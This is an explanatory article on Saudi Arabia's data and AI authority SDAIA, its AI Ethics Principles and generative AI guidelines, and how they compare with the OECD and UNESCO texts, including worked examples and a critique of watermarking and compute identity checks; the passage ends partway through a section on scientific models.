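# Saudi Arabia's AI Ethics Principles and generative AI guidelines, and their place at the Global AI Summit

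## SDAIA, its summit and the draft principles of 2022

The AI Ethics Principles are a Saudi government document that sets out seven principles for people and organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the state body in charge of data and AI policy, released a draft for comment in 2022 and the final text in September 2023. In January 2024 it added two sets of guidelines on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code), one for government and one for the public. SDAIA also hosts the Global AI Summit, a conference in Riyadh where it presented the draft principles and, later, other ethics documents. How much these documents require of a company or a ministry depends partly on their wording and partly on SDAIA's legal powers.

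### The authority and its mandate

King Salman created SDAIA on 30 August 2019 by Royal Order A/471. In the English translation in Amlak's *Royal Decrees*, the order links the authority directly to the Prime Minister and gives it a board chaired by the Deputy Prime Minister. A companion order filled eight board seats. Four went to security officials (the interior minister, the national security adviser and the heads of General Intelligence and State Security) and four to the ministers of commerce, finance, communications and economy.

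SDAIA's chairman now holds a higher office. UNA's *Under the patronage of the Saudi Crown Prince* (2025), a news agency report, gives Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's titles as both Prime Minister and chairman of SDAIA's board. The authority therefore answers to its own chairman, with no ministry in between.

SDAIA runs government data systems as well as writing policy. The royal order placed three bodies under it: a new National Center for Artificial Intelligence, a new National Data Management Office, and the existing National Information Center, which had belonged to the Interior Ministry since 1979. According to *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), an entry in the online encyclopedia Saudipedia, the authority runs a government cloud that hosts more than 149 state data centres and serves forty government entities. It has merged over 150 government datasets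 into a national data bank, and it launched the apps Tawakkalna and Tabaud during the COVID-19 pandemic.

SDAIA is also responsible for growing the AI industry. In October 2020 it launched a national strategy with targets for 2030: a place among the top fifteen countries in AI, some 75 billion riyals (about $20 billion) of investment in data and AI, three hundred start-ups and more than twenty thousand specialists. According to Saudipedia, one strand of the strategy is to build the most encouraging legislative environment for specialised companies and talent, so promoting the industry is one of the stated purposes of the rules themselves.

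SDAIA describes its own position in much the same way. Its national framework of professional standards for data and AI jobs, *الإطار الوطني للمعايير المهنية للبيانات والذكاء الاصطناعي*, presents the authority as the national reference for regulating and developing the field and, in the same sentence, as the body with primary competence over operations, research and innovation. The arrangement has some merit, since people who run large systems know where those systems go wrong. The obvious drawback is that SDAIA has to judge its own products, and a strict rule could make its own investment targets harder to meet.

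The power to regulate comes from a second act. Cabinet Decision 292, which dates from late December 2019 (27/4/1441 in the Islamic calendar), contains the authority's organisational arrangements. The Arabic text of the final principles, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2023), cites Article 4(1) of those arrangements in its preamble as the basis for SDAIA's work. Under that clause SDAIA regulates the data and AI sectors by doing the following:

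- setting policies, standards and controls for them, including rules on how to handle data and AI;
- circulating these to the relevant bodies, governmental and non-governmental;
- following up compliance, in accordance with the relevant provisions of law.

The clause allows SDAIA to set standards for private companies as well as ministries. To "follow up" compliance means to monitor it. The preamble's account of the clause mentions no fines, licences or orders to switch off a system, so on this wording any penalty would have to come from another law. This mandate lets SDAIA issue ethical principles and ask organisations how they are doing, but it leaves open what happens to an organisation that ignores the principles.

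### The summit

The Global AI Summit (GAIN) is SDAIA's conference for ministers, officials, technology executives and researchers. Its entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives the organiser's broad description of its aim, which is to bring leaders and experts together for debates that lead to "action-oriented solutions". The summit has no rule-making power, so launching a document there gives it an audience and a release date, but any legal force must come from SDAIA's mandate or from legislation.

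The Global AI Summit has taken place three times, in 2020, September 2022 and September 2024. In November 2025 SDAIA announced a fourth edition for 15–17 September 2026 at the King Abdulaziz International Conference Center, as Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia to host fourth Global AI Summit in 2026* (2025) reported. On 6 August 2026 SDAIA postponed it to 7–9 September 2027. SDAIA attributed the delay to a shared request from the summit's international partners for more consultation on the programme, given how quickly AI was developing, according to Arab News' *SDAIA reschedules fourth Global AI Summit to September 2027* (2026).

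SDAIA and UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, held UNESCO's fourth Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Riyadh during the vacated week, from 14 to 17 September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Delegations Arrive in Riyadh for UNESCO Global Forum on AI Ethics* (2026).

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

When SDAIA presented its draft in 2022, it said it had first analysed global and domestic standards for the use of AI. Two international texts were the main reference points at the time.

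The older one comes from the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich democracies. Its ministerial council adopted the OECD AI Principles on 22 May 2019 as part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The five principles cover inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The text also makes five recommendations to governments, on research funding, the wider AI ecosystem, the policy environment, skills and jobs, and international co-operation. The OECD updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023 and revised the text more widely in May 2024, so SDAIA's drafters in 2022 had only the 2019 version to work from. An OECD recommendation is a political commitment that is not legally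 binding, though the OECD expects those who sign up to do their best to carry it out.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence followed in November 2021, endorsed by 193 countries. It is longer and more ambitious. It sets out four values, including human rights and dignity, and a flourishing environment, and ten principles, including proportionality, fairness, privacy, human oversight, transparency and accountability. It also covers policy areas such as education, health, gender and labour. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025), a study of the six Gulf monarchies by Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, classes both the Recommendation and the OECD principles as non-binding agreements.

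Saudi Arabia, as a UNESCO member state, took part in adopting the Recommendation. Saudi press reports often call the Kingdom one of the earliest countries to adopt it, but this means little because the member states adopted it together, and Albous and colleagues record all six Gulf states as participants. The Kingdom later took a more specific step by completing UNESCO's readiness assessment, a review of how well prepared a country is for AI, which UNESCO published in December 2024.

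Saudi Arabia's connection to the OECD text took longer to become formal. The Kingdom is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed the G20 AI Principles, which drew on the OECD's, at their Osaka summit in June 2019. It had therefore given political support to the substance of the OECD principles three years before it had a draft of its own. But welcoming principles in a leaders' declaration is a weaker commitment than adhering to the OECD Recommendation, which non-members may do. Saudi Arabia was not among the eight non-members that had adhered by December 2023, which were Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine (OECD, 2024).

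Saudi Arabia has since joined. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation on AI* (2025) reported on 23 June 2025 that the OECD had announced the Kingdom's adherence, with SDAIA as its representative, and put the number of non-member adherents at ten. In February 2026 Saudi Arabia entered the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, according to the OECD, which runs the partnership jointly with its members. This supports the earlier report, because candidates must show their commitment to the Recommendation by adhering to it, as Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia becomes member of OECD-hosted GPAI* explains. The order of events matters when comparing the texts, because SDAIA wrote both the 2022 draft and the 2023 text before the Kingdom had formally promised to follow the OECD's.

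### The draft of 2022

SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed al-Shahrani, says in Al-Eqtisadiah's *سدايا* (2026) that work on the principles began in 2021, the year UNESCO adopted its own text. SDAIA first told the public about the draft on 17 August 2022, when it announced on LinkedIn that it was seeking comments on a project called Principles of Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, as DataGuidance's *Saudi Arabia* (2022) recorded. The consultation was already open when the second Global AI Summit took place four weeks later, and the summit gave it much more publicity. On 14 September the Saudi press reported from there that the Kingdom had announced its AI Ethics Principles for public consultation.

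Officials described the draft as a practical guide to building ethics into every stage of an AI system's life, from design onwards. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia announces AI Ethics Principles for public consultation* (2022) called it an operational framework that organisations could use to promote AI while limiting its irresponsible use. The rest of the announcement also put promotion first. Abdullah Alghamdi, SDAIA's president, said the principles would help the country "move into the next generation of innovation" and that SDAIA had done an excellent job. Majid Altuwaijri, chief executive of the National Center for AI, spoke first of putting AI into existing processes and operations and then of doing so "in a measured, data-responsible and ethical way". Both men spoke for the authority that wrote the draft, since the centre is under SDAIA. GDN Online, which carried the same announcement,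 tied the principles to Vision 2030, the Kingdom's plan to make its economy less dependent on oil, and to national strategies for AI adoption, research and growth.

The two officials presented the draft as a help to those adopting AI. Neither mentioned people whom an AI system might harm, or what such a person could do about it. This does not make the principles insincere, because a government that wants people to use AI has good reason to want them to trust it. The OECD also presents its text as a way to foster both innovation and trust.

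The draft had seven headings, and SDAIA kept all of them in the final version:

1. fairness
2. privacy and security
3. humanity
4. social and environmental benefits
5. reliability and safety
6. transparency and explainability
7. accountability and responsibility

Most of the seven principles would be familiar to readers of the OECD list. "Humanity" is the least self-explanatory, and is best explained alongside the final text. The draft was aimed at public, private and non-profit bodies that were developing or adopting AI.

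The draft stood out for its waiver provision. According to a legal summary on the site of GCC BDI, an institute for company directors in the Gulf, an organisation could build an AI system that did not comply with certain parts of the framework if it could demonstrate, with good cause, that the system's purpose was to maintain public health, protect people's lives or protect the vital interests of the Kingdom. DataGuidance instead describes the public-health exemption as an exclusion from the draft's scope, which would mean that the builder did not have to make a case that someone could reject.

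On either reading, the three grounds differ greatly in how easily an outsider can check them. An outsider can more or less tell whether a hospital triage tool serves public health or saves lives. "Vital interests of the Kingdom" is much less definite, and in practice the state would decide what it covers. Policing, border control and intelligence work could all plausibly qualify, and the heads of several agencies that do such work had seats on SDAIA's first board. Fairness, privacy and transparency matter a great deal to the people subject to these uses. Public health was also a realistic case, since SDAIA had launched two pandemic apps of its own, though it is unclear whether the draft would have counted them as AI.

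As GCC BDI summarises it, the waiver depended on the system's purpose, and a purpose such as national security has no end date. A defender of the waiver could reply that emergencies leave no time for a bias audit, and that an open exception is more honest than a rule that officials quietly break. That argument works best for the first two grounds and for a limited time. SDAIA dropped the waiver from the 2023 text.

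Sources differ on the status of the 2022 document. GCC BDI calls it version 1.0 and its successor "AI Principles 2.0", and al-Shahrani said in September 2026 that issuing its principles in 2022 put Saudi Arabia among the pioneers. But the cover of *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, dated September 2023, reads "first edition". By SDAIA's own numbering, it presented a consultation draft at the 2022 summit, and the Kingdom had no finished AI ethics principles until a year later.

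## The final AI Ethics Principles of 2023, beside the OECD and UNESCO texts

SDAIA published the final AI Ethics Principles in September 2023, halfway between the 2022 and 2024 summits, so they had no conference launch. It announced them on social media, as Lexis Middle East's legal news note *Final Version of Artificial Intelligence Principles Approved* (2023) reported on 21 September. The cover of the Arabic original, *مبادئ أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, gives the month but no day.

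Legal commentary has made the version numbers confusing. Baker McKenzie's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority reveals AI Ethics Principles 2.0* uses the same label as GCC BDI. JD Supra's *AI Watch Global Regulatory Tracker* still describes the September 2023 text as a draft, but Lexology's *Artificial Intelligence Law* correctly calls it the final version.

### Changes from the draft

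The final version drops the draft's waiver, but smaller exceptions remain in individual principles. For example, SDAIA says AI systems should not harm people's freedom of choice "without justification", but does not explain what would count as a justification.

The main addition is a section that sorts AI systems into four risk tiers. As Lexis Middle East notes, SDAIA also added voluntary registration and incentive badges and pointed developers to ISO 23894, an international standard on managing AI risk.

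Under the Arabic text, the principles apply to public, private and non-profit bodies, and to individuals, that develop or adopt AI. Baker McKenzie, writing in English, describes a wider scope that includes everyone affected by AI, including workers and consumers. The Arabic wording makes more sense, since the principles give consumers nothing to comply with.

SDAIA defines an AI system as a set of predictive models and algorithms for analysing data, predicting the future or making decisions easier. This definition fits a credit-scoring system better than a chatbot. The OECD's definition, revised in November 2023, explicitly covers systems that produce content.

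### The four risk tiers

| Risk tier | SDAIA's examples | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Spam filters | No restrictions, though SDAIA recommends following the principles |
| Limited | Technical programs related to "function, development and performance" | The principles apply |
| High | None; the test is a high risk to fundamental human rights | Conformity assessments "before and after", plus the principles and any relevant law |
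| Unacceptable | Social scoring, exploitation of children, distortion of behaviour that is likely to cause physical or psychological harm | A ban |

The high tier is the only one without an example, yet it matters most in practice. It covers systems that are dangerous enough to need checking but that people will still build because they are useful.

SDAIA does not say who carries out the conformity assessments. It could be the organisation's own AI system assessor (the person or firm that audits its systems), an outside auditor or SDAIA itself. SDAIA's list of its own tasks includes updating the principles, giving advice and measuring the compliance of organisations that register, but not assessing high-risk systems. The document contains no standard for passing, no certificate and no consequence for failing. SDAIA also does not specify which event the assessments come before and after, though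 it presumably means the system's launch.

Nobody has the job of assigning systems to tiers either. In practice the developer will do it, and can avoid all the assessments by choosing "limited".

The scheme closely resembles the European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act. Albous and colleagues describe the Act as imposing heavier requirements on uses with greater potential impact. The Commission had the same four levels and gave spam filters as an example of the lowest. It also proposed bans on social scoring and on manipulation that causes physical or psychological harm. SDAIA went further on social scoring, since the Commission's draft banned it only for public authorities and those acting for them.

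The EU draft had much more detailed rules for its tiers. An annex listed the high-risk uses, and the draft specified who would assess them, usually the provider itself, with outside bodies for some biometric systems. A tier with no examples and no assessor gives little help to a company with a borderline system, though SDAIA could reasonably have left out such detail in 2023, when the EU had not yet finished its own law.

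### The stages and the seven principles

SDAIA divides the life of an AI system into four stages and spells out the duties under each principle stage by stage:

- planning and design, in which the team defines the problem, chooses a technique and studies the risks and the alternatives
- data preparation, in which it collects, cleans and checks the data
- building and measuring performance, in which it trains, tunes and tests the model
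- deployment and monitoring, in which it puts the model to use, watches how it performs and decides whether the design needs to change

SDAIA's sequence has no stage for retiring a system, although SDAIA does ask developers to plan how to stop one that misbehaves. UNESCO (2021) follows a system through to "end-of-use, disassembly and termination", which raises questions such as what happens to the personal data afterwards.

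The fairness principle has the most technical detail. During planning, the developer chooses how to measure fairness and sets the point at which a result counts as unfair. The developer must then keep sensitive data out of the model's inputs unless the system's accuracy or purpose makes that impossible, in which case the developer must justify using the data and identify a substitute. Leaving an attribute out is a weak safeguard by itself, because a model can often infer it from other data. SDAIA partly addresses this by asking operators to check after launch that the system affects different groups equally or similarly.

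Under the privacy and security principle, a developer may use only the minimum personal data the system needs, and must assess the impact before processing any, in line with the Personal Data Protection Law. A system that profiles individuals or groups must either follow a code from the sector's regulator or have the approval of the chief data officer, who works for the organisation that wants to do the profiling.

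SDAIA's "Humanity" principle calls for building AI around human rights and cultural values. Systems should not deceive or manipulate people, and should strengthen human skills and let people make their own choices. Designers must work out at the start how a system will fit with fundamental rights and the Kingdom's cultural and social values, and operators must keep checking that it does.

The principle of social and environmental benefits is vaguer. Its clearest duty is to keep assessing a system's social, cultural, economic and environmental effects. A related item in the annexed checklist is more specific and covers whether the team has a way to tell if the system encourages people to become attached to it.

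The reliability and safety principle means that a system does what its designers intended and does not endanger people. SDAIA's example is a self-driving car that fails to recognise living beings or encounters a situation its training did not cover. Developers must test for unexpected events. This principle also contains the rules on human oversight and surveillance, which come almost word for word from UNESCO's text.

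The transparency and explainability principle requires a system to have an information section with an overview of its decisions, and a procedure for recording and resolving complaints. People affected by a result can ask the operator or developer to explain it, but how much they will learn is uncertain because the developer sets the level of transparency for each group, and what it shares depends partly on the "target market".

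The accountability and responsibility principle applies to designers, developers, operators and assessors. The organisation should name these people and make sure they can be reached. Baker McKenzie writes that they are "ethically responsible and liable", but the Arabic text refers only to ethical responsibility, so the principle gives an injured person no new ground for a lawsuit.

### A hiring model as an example

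Suppose a retailer in Riyadh wants a model that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The retailer would first find the model's risk tier. Such a model can discriminate and shut people out of work, so "high" is the sensible choice.

The Arabic is ambiguous, though, because the word for "function" in the limited tier, *wazifa*, is also the ordinary word for a job. A software vendor could read the phrase as "programs related to the job, development and performance", which sounds like personnel software. SDAIA probably meant technical functions, but one example in the high tier would have settled the matter. The EU's 2021 draft included such an example, listing software for screening job applications as high-risk.

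In the planning stage the retailer writes down what the model is for, who might lose out and how it will measure fairness. If the model shortlists 30 of every 100 men who apply and 21 of every 100 women, women succeed at 70% of the men's rate. SDAIA gives no figure for the lowest acceptable rate, so the retailer sets its own limit, and the same model would fail at a limit of 80% but pass at 65%.

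Next, the retailer must check that its old applications do not systematically leave out some groups, and must remove sensitive data. SDAIA's definition of sensitive data covers race, ethnicity, religious and political belief, health, genetic, biometric and criminal data, and unknown parentage. It does not include sex or age, although the fairness principle lists both as grounds on which a system must not single out groups, so a careful retailer would have to add them to its own list.

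When the model is ready, the team tests it against the limit. If the model fails, the retailer must record the reasons and justifications, but the fairness principle does not expressly require the retailer to drop it. The conformity assessment should rule out a model that fails. A retailer that buys the model from a supplier must confirm before the purchase that it can get all the documentation.

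After launch, the retailer monitors the results and revises the model if they drift past the limit. According to Annex A, which describes ten tools for putting the principles into practice, the retailer should also publish a fairness report in plain language. The annex suggests software for testing fairness, including packages from Google and Microsoft.

Annex C has a checklist of 75 questions: 28 on planning, 14 on data, 13 on building and 20 on deployment. Each carries the name of a principle and a note on whether it binds third parties. For the hiring model, the useful ones include these:

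- Does the design keep people from trusting the system too much?
- Has the team identified sensitive attributes and set a limit for unfairness?
- Does the team have a justification for any sensitive data in the model?
- Can people get compensation if the system harms them?

The questions are good, and a team that answered them honestly would probably build a better model. But the annex sets no pass mark, and the retailer answers them itself. SDAIA defines the end user as whoever uses the goods or services that an AI system produces, which here most naturally means the recruiter rather than the rejected applicant. The checklist question about explaining results mentions only end users, so the applicant has to rely on the broader wording of the transparency principle, which includes anyone affected.

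### Comparison with the OECD and UNESCO texts

The three texts cover largely the same subjects:

| 2023 text | Closest part of the OECD AI Principles | Closest part of the UNESCO Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy | Fairness and non-discrimination |
| Privacy and security | The same principle for privacy; robustness, security and safety for the rest | Privacy and data protection; safety and security |
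| Humanity | Human rights and human-centred values | Human rights and dignity; human oversight |
| Social and environmental benefits | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Sustainability |
| Reliability and safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safety and security; proportionality and do no harm |
| Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability | Transparency and explainability |
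| Accountability and responsibility | Accountability | Responsibility and accountability |

Two of UNESCO's ten principles have no equivalent among SDAIA's seven: public awareness and literacy, and governance that involves many different groups. SDAIA does commit to raising awareness of its principles, but that is narrower than teaching the public about AI.

The closest match in wording is between SDAIA's reliability principle and paragraph 26 of the UNESCO Recommendation, which make similar points in the same order. Paragraph 26 says that "final human determination should apply" to decisions that are irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death, then rejects the use of AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. SDAIA leaves out decisions that are merely hard to reverse, and it asks for human oversight where UNESCO calls for a human to make the final decision.

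That second change weakens the principles. If a hospital used software to decide which patients get the last intensive-care beds, a doctor who watched a screen and could step in would count as human oversight. UNESCO's wording would require the doctor to make the decision. UNESCO's paragraph 36 adds that, as a rule, people should not cede life-and-death decisions to AI systems, and SDAIA has no such rule. In SDAIA's favour, its oversight clause uses "must" where UNESCO uses "should".

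The Saudi text also treats social scoring and mass surveillance differently. It names social scoring in both the banned tier and the reliability principle, but mass surveillance only in the principle, where SDAIA writes that AI "should not" be used for it. The banned tier's list is open-ended, so one could argue that it also covers mass surveillance as a threat to people's rights.

SDAIA's additions are mostly practical. The checklist, the tools and the duties for each stage give more detail on how to build a system than either international text does. SDAIA also adds the Kingdom's cultural values, which appear beside human rights at every stage of the humanity principle and in several checklist questions.

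There is a good case for including local values. UNESCO warns that AI can disrupt "local and regional ethical standards and values", and Albous and colleagues point to worries that countries of the global North dominate the debate on AI ethics. SDAIA tells developers to respect both the Kingdom's values and human rights, but it neither defines those values nor explains what to do when they conflict with a human right. The developer of a content filter, for example, might have to choose between free expression and a social norm. Under UNESCO's test for such conflicts, any limit on human rights must have a lawful basis and be reasonable, necessary and proportionate.

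The Saudi text falls furthest short of the other two in what it offers people whom a system has treated wrongly. UNESCO calls for an "effective remedy" against discrimination, and for people to be able to put their case to a member of staff who can review and correct a decision. The OECD asks for enough information to let people challenge a result. Under the Saudi text, people can complain and ask for an explanation, but compensation appears only in two of the checklist's 75 questions, and nobody is required to have the power to reverse the decision.

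Independent oversight is also limited. SDAIA mentions internal and external audits, and its checklist includes a question on whether workers and outsiders can report problems. The UNESCO text goes further by including public oversight and protection for whistle-blowers. The Saudi text leaves follow-up to SDAIA, which would also have to check its own systems.

The word "democratic" does not occur in the Saudi principles. The OECD asks those who build and use AI to respect democratic values and internationally recognised labour rights, and UNESCO wants civil society and marginalised groups to take part in governing AI. SDAIA's nearest equivalent is a checklist question about involving stakeholders in developing and using a particular system. The omission of democratic values is unsurprising in a monarchy, but Saudi Arabia endorsed a text that contains them when it adhered to the OECD Recommendation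 in 2025. The first edition of its own principles does not reflect that endorsement.

### The Siyasat study

Researchers at Imam Abdulrahman Bin Faisal University have tried to use the principles to assess organisations' AI policies. *Siyasat* (2025), Arabic for "policies", describes a web tool that drafts an AI policy in Arabic or checks and rewrites an existing one. The tool runs on GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model that was already old by then. For each request, it looks up relevant passages in a small collection of documents and adds them to the model's instructions. It checks uploaded policies against the seven principles and eleven points of structure.

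The collection contains SDAIA's principles and ten model policies for fields such as health, banking and the media. Twelve experts wrote the policies for the project, so the study does not show how well real Saudi organisations follow the principles.

The team scored the output with BERTScore, which estimates how close a text is in meaning to a reference text, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much a model's outputs resemble each other. New policies scored 0.890 on BERTScore and 0.871 on Self-BLEU, and improved ones scored 0.870 and 0.980. The maximum on both measures is roughly 1.

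These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The reference policies seem to be the same ones the tool draws on, which would raise the first score. Researchers often treat a high Self-BLEU as a sign of too little variety, but this team counts it as consistency, which is reasonable for formal documents. Neither score measures compliance, since a company could produce a policy that covers all seven principles in polished Arabic without changing how it uses AI.

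The researchers instructed the model to write "must" and "prohibited" and to avoid the Arabic for "should", which they considered non-committal. SDAIA used "should not" in its own principles when it addressed mass surveillance.

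## The generative AI guidelines of 2024 and the 2025 edition

SDAIA published generative AI guidelines for government on 10 January 2024, four months after the final AI Ethics Principles, and guidelines for the public a day later. DataGuidance's *SDAIA publishes guidelines on generative AI for Government and general public* gives these dates, but JD Supra dates both documents 1 January. The next Global AI Summit was eight months away, so the guidelines were not launched at a conference either.

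SDAIA published an awareness guide on 20 December 2023 explaining how generative models work and what they are good for, according to DataGuidance's *SDAIA publishes guide on generative AI* (2024). The January guidelines that followed were meant to help government agencies, and through them companies and individuals, keep up with a fast-changing technology, according to Arab News' *Saudi data chiefs issue new guidelines on safe use of generative AI* (2024). The article mentions ordinary office uses, such as summarising long texts and drafting memos, letters and job descriptions.

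### The government guidelines

The government guidelines explain how staff should use generative AI with government data. They cover the seven principles, roles within each organisation, and benefits and risks, and end with common scenarios and a checklist. DataGuidance describes much of this as a breakdown of rules that were already mandatory, so an official who ignores the guidelines may also be breaking an older data rule.

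The law firm CMS's country guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*, gives the fullest account of the rules. Staff must follow the government's data classification, which grades information by sensitivity, and must not put restricted data into generative AI tools. A person must review all output, a stricter requirement than the 2023 text's clause on human oversight.

The guidelines also cover the use of generative AI in critical decisions and make each organisation's data office responsible for ethical and legal oversight, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published SDAIA Generative Artificial Intelligence Guidelines for Optimal Adoption in Government Entities*. Officials can therefore consult that office, but it is not independent of their organisation.

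### A citizen's complaint as an example

An official at a regional health office might receive a four-page complaint from a woman who says a clinic turned her father away three times. The letter includes her father's name, identity number and diagnosis, and the official might want to use a free public chatbot to summarize it in a paragraph.

The official first has to check how the office classifies complaints. If the letter counts as restricted, the official must not enter it into the chatbot. Even if it isn't restricted, the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL) applies, because the letter describes a named man's health. *Guide to generative AI*, by the lawyer Randall Walker, explains that the law requires explicit consent, limits organisations to the data they need for a specific purpose and restricts transfers abroad. Walker is writing for businesses, and a public body may have other legal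 grounds for handling a complaint. But the woman sent the letter to the health office, not to a chatbot company, and her father, whose health it describes, may not know about it.

If the company's servers are outside the Kingdom, the office would also be sending health data abroad. SDAIA has separate guidance on assessing the risk of such transfers. One phase of the assessment covers possible harm to Saudi Arabia's national interests, according to Baker McKenzie's *New guidelines on personal data transfer risk assessment published*.

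Removing the name and number helps, but in a small town the diagnosis, clinic and three dates could be enough to identify the father. The shortened letter is also still government data, so the official should ask the data office before pasting it into an outside tool.

If the data office agrees, the official then has to check the summary against the letter. A chatbot might write that the clinic turned the father away just once, and a colleague who saw only the summary would take the case less seriously. A proper check means reading all four pages, which is the work the official hoped to avoid, so the time saved goes mostly to colleagues who read the checked summary later.

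Using the summary to send the complaint to the right department is fairly harmless, but deciding whether the clinic did wrong is a critical decision, and the official should make it from the original letter. An office with hundreds of complaints a week would do better to run its own model, perhaps on SDAIA's government cloud, so that the letters stay within government. Somebody would still have to check the summaries.

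### The public guidelines and their 2025 edition

SDAIA issued an Arabic edition of the public guidelines in May 2025 under the title *مبادئ الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي للعموم* ("Generative AI Principles for the Public"). It seems to differ little from the 2024 edition. The seven risks and 24 countermeasures match the headings that JD Supra lists from that edition, except that leaks of "classified" data are now leaks of "sensitive" data, which may only be a difference in translation. The introduction still says that generative AI has attracted attention "in recent months", although ChatGPT had been released two and a half years earlier.

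The 2025 edition may have added an instruction to sort each system into one of the four risk tiers of the 2023 text. JD Supra says that the 2024 guidelines had no risk categories, but it may mean only that they had none of their own. The 2025 edition does not cover AI agents, which take actions such as sending emails or making payments. This omission matters because much of SDAIA's advice assumes that a person sees the output before anything happens.

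The guidelines apply to anyone in Saudi Arabia who designs, develops, deploys, uses or is affected by generative AI. SDAIA also says in the guidelines that the AI Ethics Principles cover consumers, which supports Baker McKenzie's broad reading of the principles' scope.

SDAIA restates all seven principles and lists duties under five of them. The other two (humanity, and social and environmental benefits) get only a paragraph each. SDAIA addresses every list to "developers and users" together, so some duties are hard for users to follow. A student with a chatbot cannot test the model's code for bias or design it to cope with uncertainty. The transparency duties are more practical: tell people when they are dealing with AI, label the messages it writes, and offer a human contact to those who prefer one. The health office could follow all of these if it used a chatbot to draft its replies.

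The second half of the document covers the risks:

| Risk | Developers and service providers | Organisations and users |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes and disinformation | Watermark output; screen it for hate speech, requests for money and the faces or voices of public figures; check the identity of computing customers | Run training and awareness campaigns |
| Threats to safety | Filter training data, prompts and output; verify the users of risky scientific models | No separate duty |
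| False output | Estimate accuracy, cite sources and warn when unsure | Check content against reliable sources |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Let users refuse to have their data used for training, and delete their prompts on request | Keep classified information out of external tools; train staff |
| Exam and certificate fraud | No separate duty | Redesign assessments; write rules with students and teachers |
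| Copyright infringement | Obtain licences and permission; pay creators | Check what the developer trained the model on |
| Changing output | No separate duty | Mark and test AI-written code; keep up with updates |

Many chatbots already do some of this, such as citing sources. Estimating the accuracy of an answer is harder because, as SDAIA points out, a model's answer can sound very confident even when it is made up. SDAIA ultimately makes the user responsible for checking.

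On exams, SDAIA is most concerned about certificates that give access to critical infrastructure or a licence to practise medicine. It suggests in-person assessment and new question formats, which are workable but expensive. It also recommends teaching students to write better prompts, which is useful but does not prevent cheating. Saudi universities have had to write their own rules. In January 2024 Abdullah Alakeel, chairman of the Saudi Scientific Research and Innovation Association, told Arab News that students in the Kingdom were not allowed to use generative AI for learning. By March 2025 King Saud University had a guide for students and staff, *دليل إرشادات استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي في التعليم*, which calls for clear controls on AI in coursework, assessment and research.

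### Watermarks in every system

SDAIA says that all generative AI systems must include identifiable watermarks, so that individuals and security agencies can spot fakes and report them. Each model's developer would have to add them, and most leading developers are in the United States or China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how hard it is for economies without a leading developer to govern models from companies they can neither license nor tax. Of the twenty jurisdictions it studied, none outside the EU has a binding rule that requires developers to evaluate their models.

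Whether a watermark works depends on the medium. For images and video, SDAIA suggests a visible overprint or a mark in the encoding, and for sound, a hidden snippet or an altered echo. For text, which has much less room to hide a mark, it proposes special groups of words and characters, or non-standard fonts. Pasting the text into a plain-text editor removes the font, and a search-and-replace removes odd characters.

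Patterns in the choice of words are more promising. In one common method, software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary in half before the model chooses each word, then nudges the model towards one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the words from that half.

Suppose a text has 200 words and 140 are favoured. Chance alone would give about 100, with a standard deviation of about 7, so the count is more than five standard deviations too high, which practically rules out coincidence. Many scam messages are only about 20 words long. If 14 of those words are favoured, the proportion is the same, but about one ordinary message in 17 would score at least that high by chance.

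Google has put a statistical watermark in text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, so the technique can work in a large commercial service. But Google acknowledges that thorough rewriting or translation greatly weakens the signal, a serious limitation in a country where people often switch between Arabic and English.

Watermarking the output of every system is not workable. Someone who downloads an open model controls the step that picks each word, so they can leave the watermark out. Developers also use different keys, so a police officer with a suspicious text would have to try one detector after another. SDAIA does not ask for a shared detector, and even with one, a text without a watermark could still have come from a machine.

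Saudi AI principles for the media call for disclosure of synthetic content, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia sets out AI principles for media* (2026). SDAIA's separate deepfake guidelines also cover watermarking.

### Identity checks for computing power

The other demanding measure against deepfakes is customer verification. SDAIA wants companies that rent out large amounts of computing power or supply specialised chips to check customers' identities as banks do, for instance by asking for a passport.

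Cloud companies could run these checks, since they already bill their customers, and banks have run such checks for years. In Saudi Arabia, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission, which regulates cloud computing and data centres, as CMS notes, is probably the body best placed to press them, rather than SDAIA. Chip makers would find the checks harder because many chips pass through resellers.

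The bigger problem is that a fraudster may not need a cloud account, because software that clones a voice or swaps a face can run on a good home computer. Identity checks would do more to deter people who need a lot of computing power, such as those training a large model. But SDAIA sets no minimum amount of computing power for the checks, so a student who rents one chip for an afternoon would also have to show a passport.

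### Dangerous data and scientific models

To reduce threats to safety, SDAIA tells developers to limit potentially dangerous information in their training data and to assume that the public can access whatever remains. It also says scientists should not release models that could pose a threat, such as those for protein synthesis, unless users first verify their identity and intended research.

The concern is reasonable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues warn in *A Call for Built-In Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI Tools* that people could misuse models for protein engineering and related work to make viruses more virulent or design toxins.

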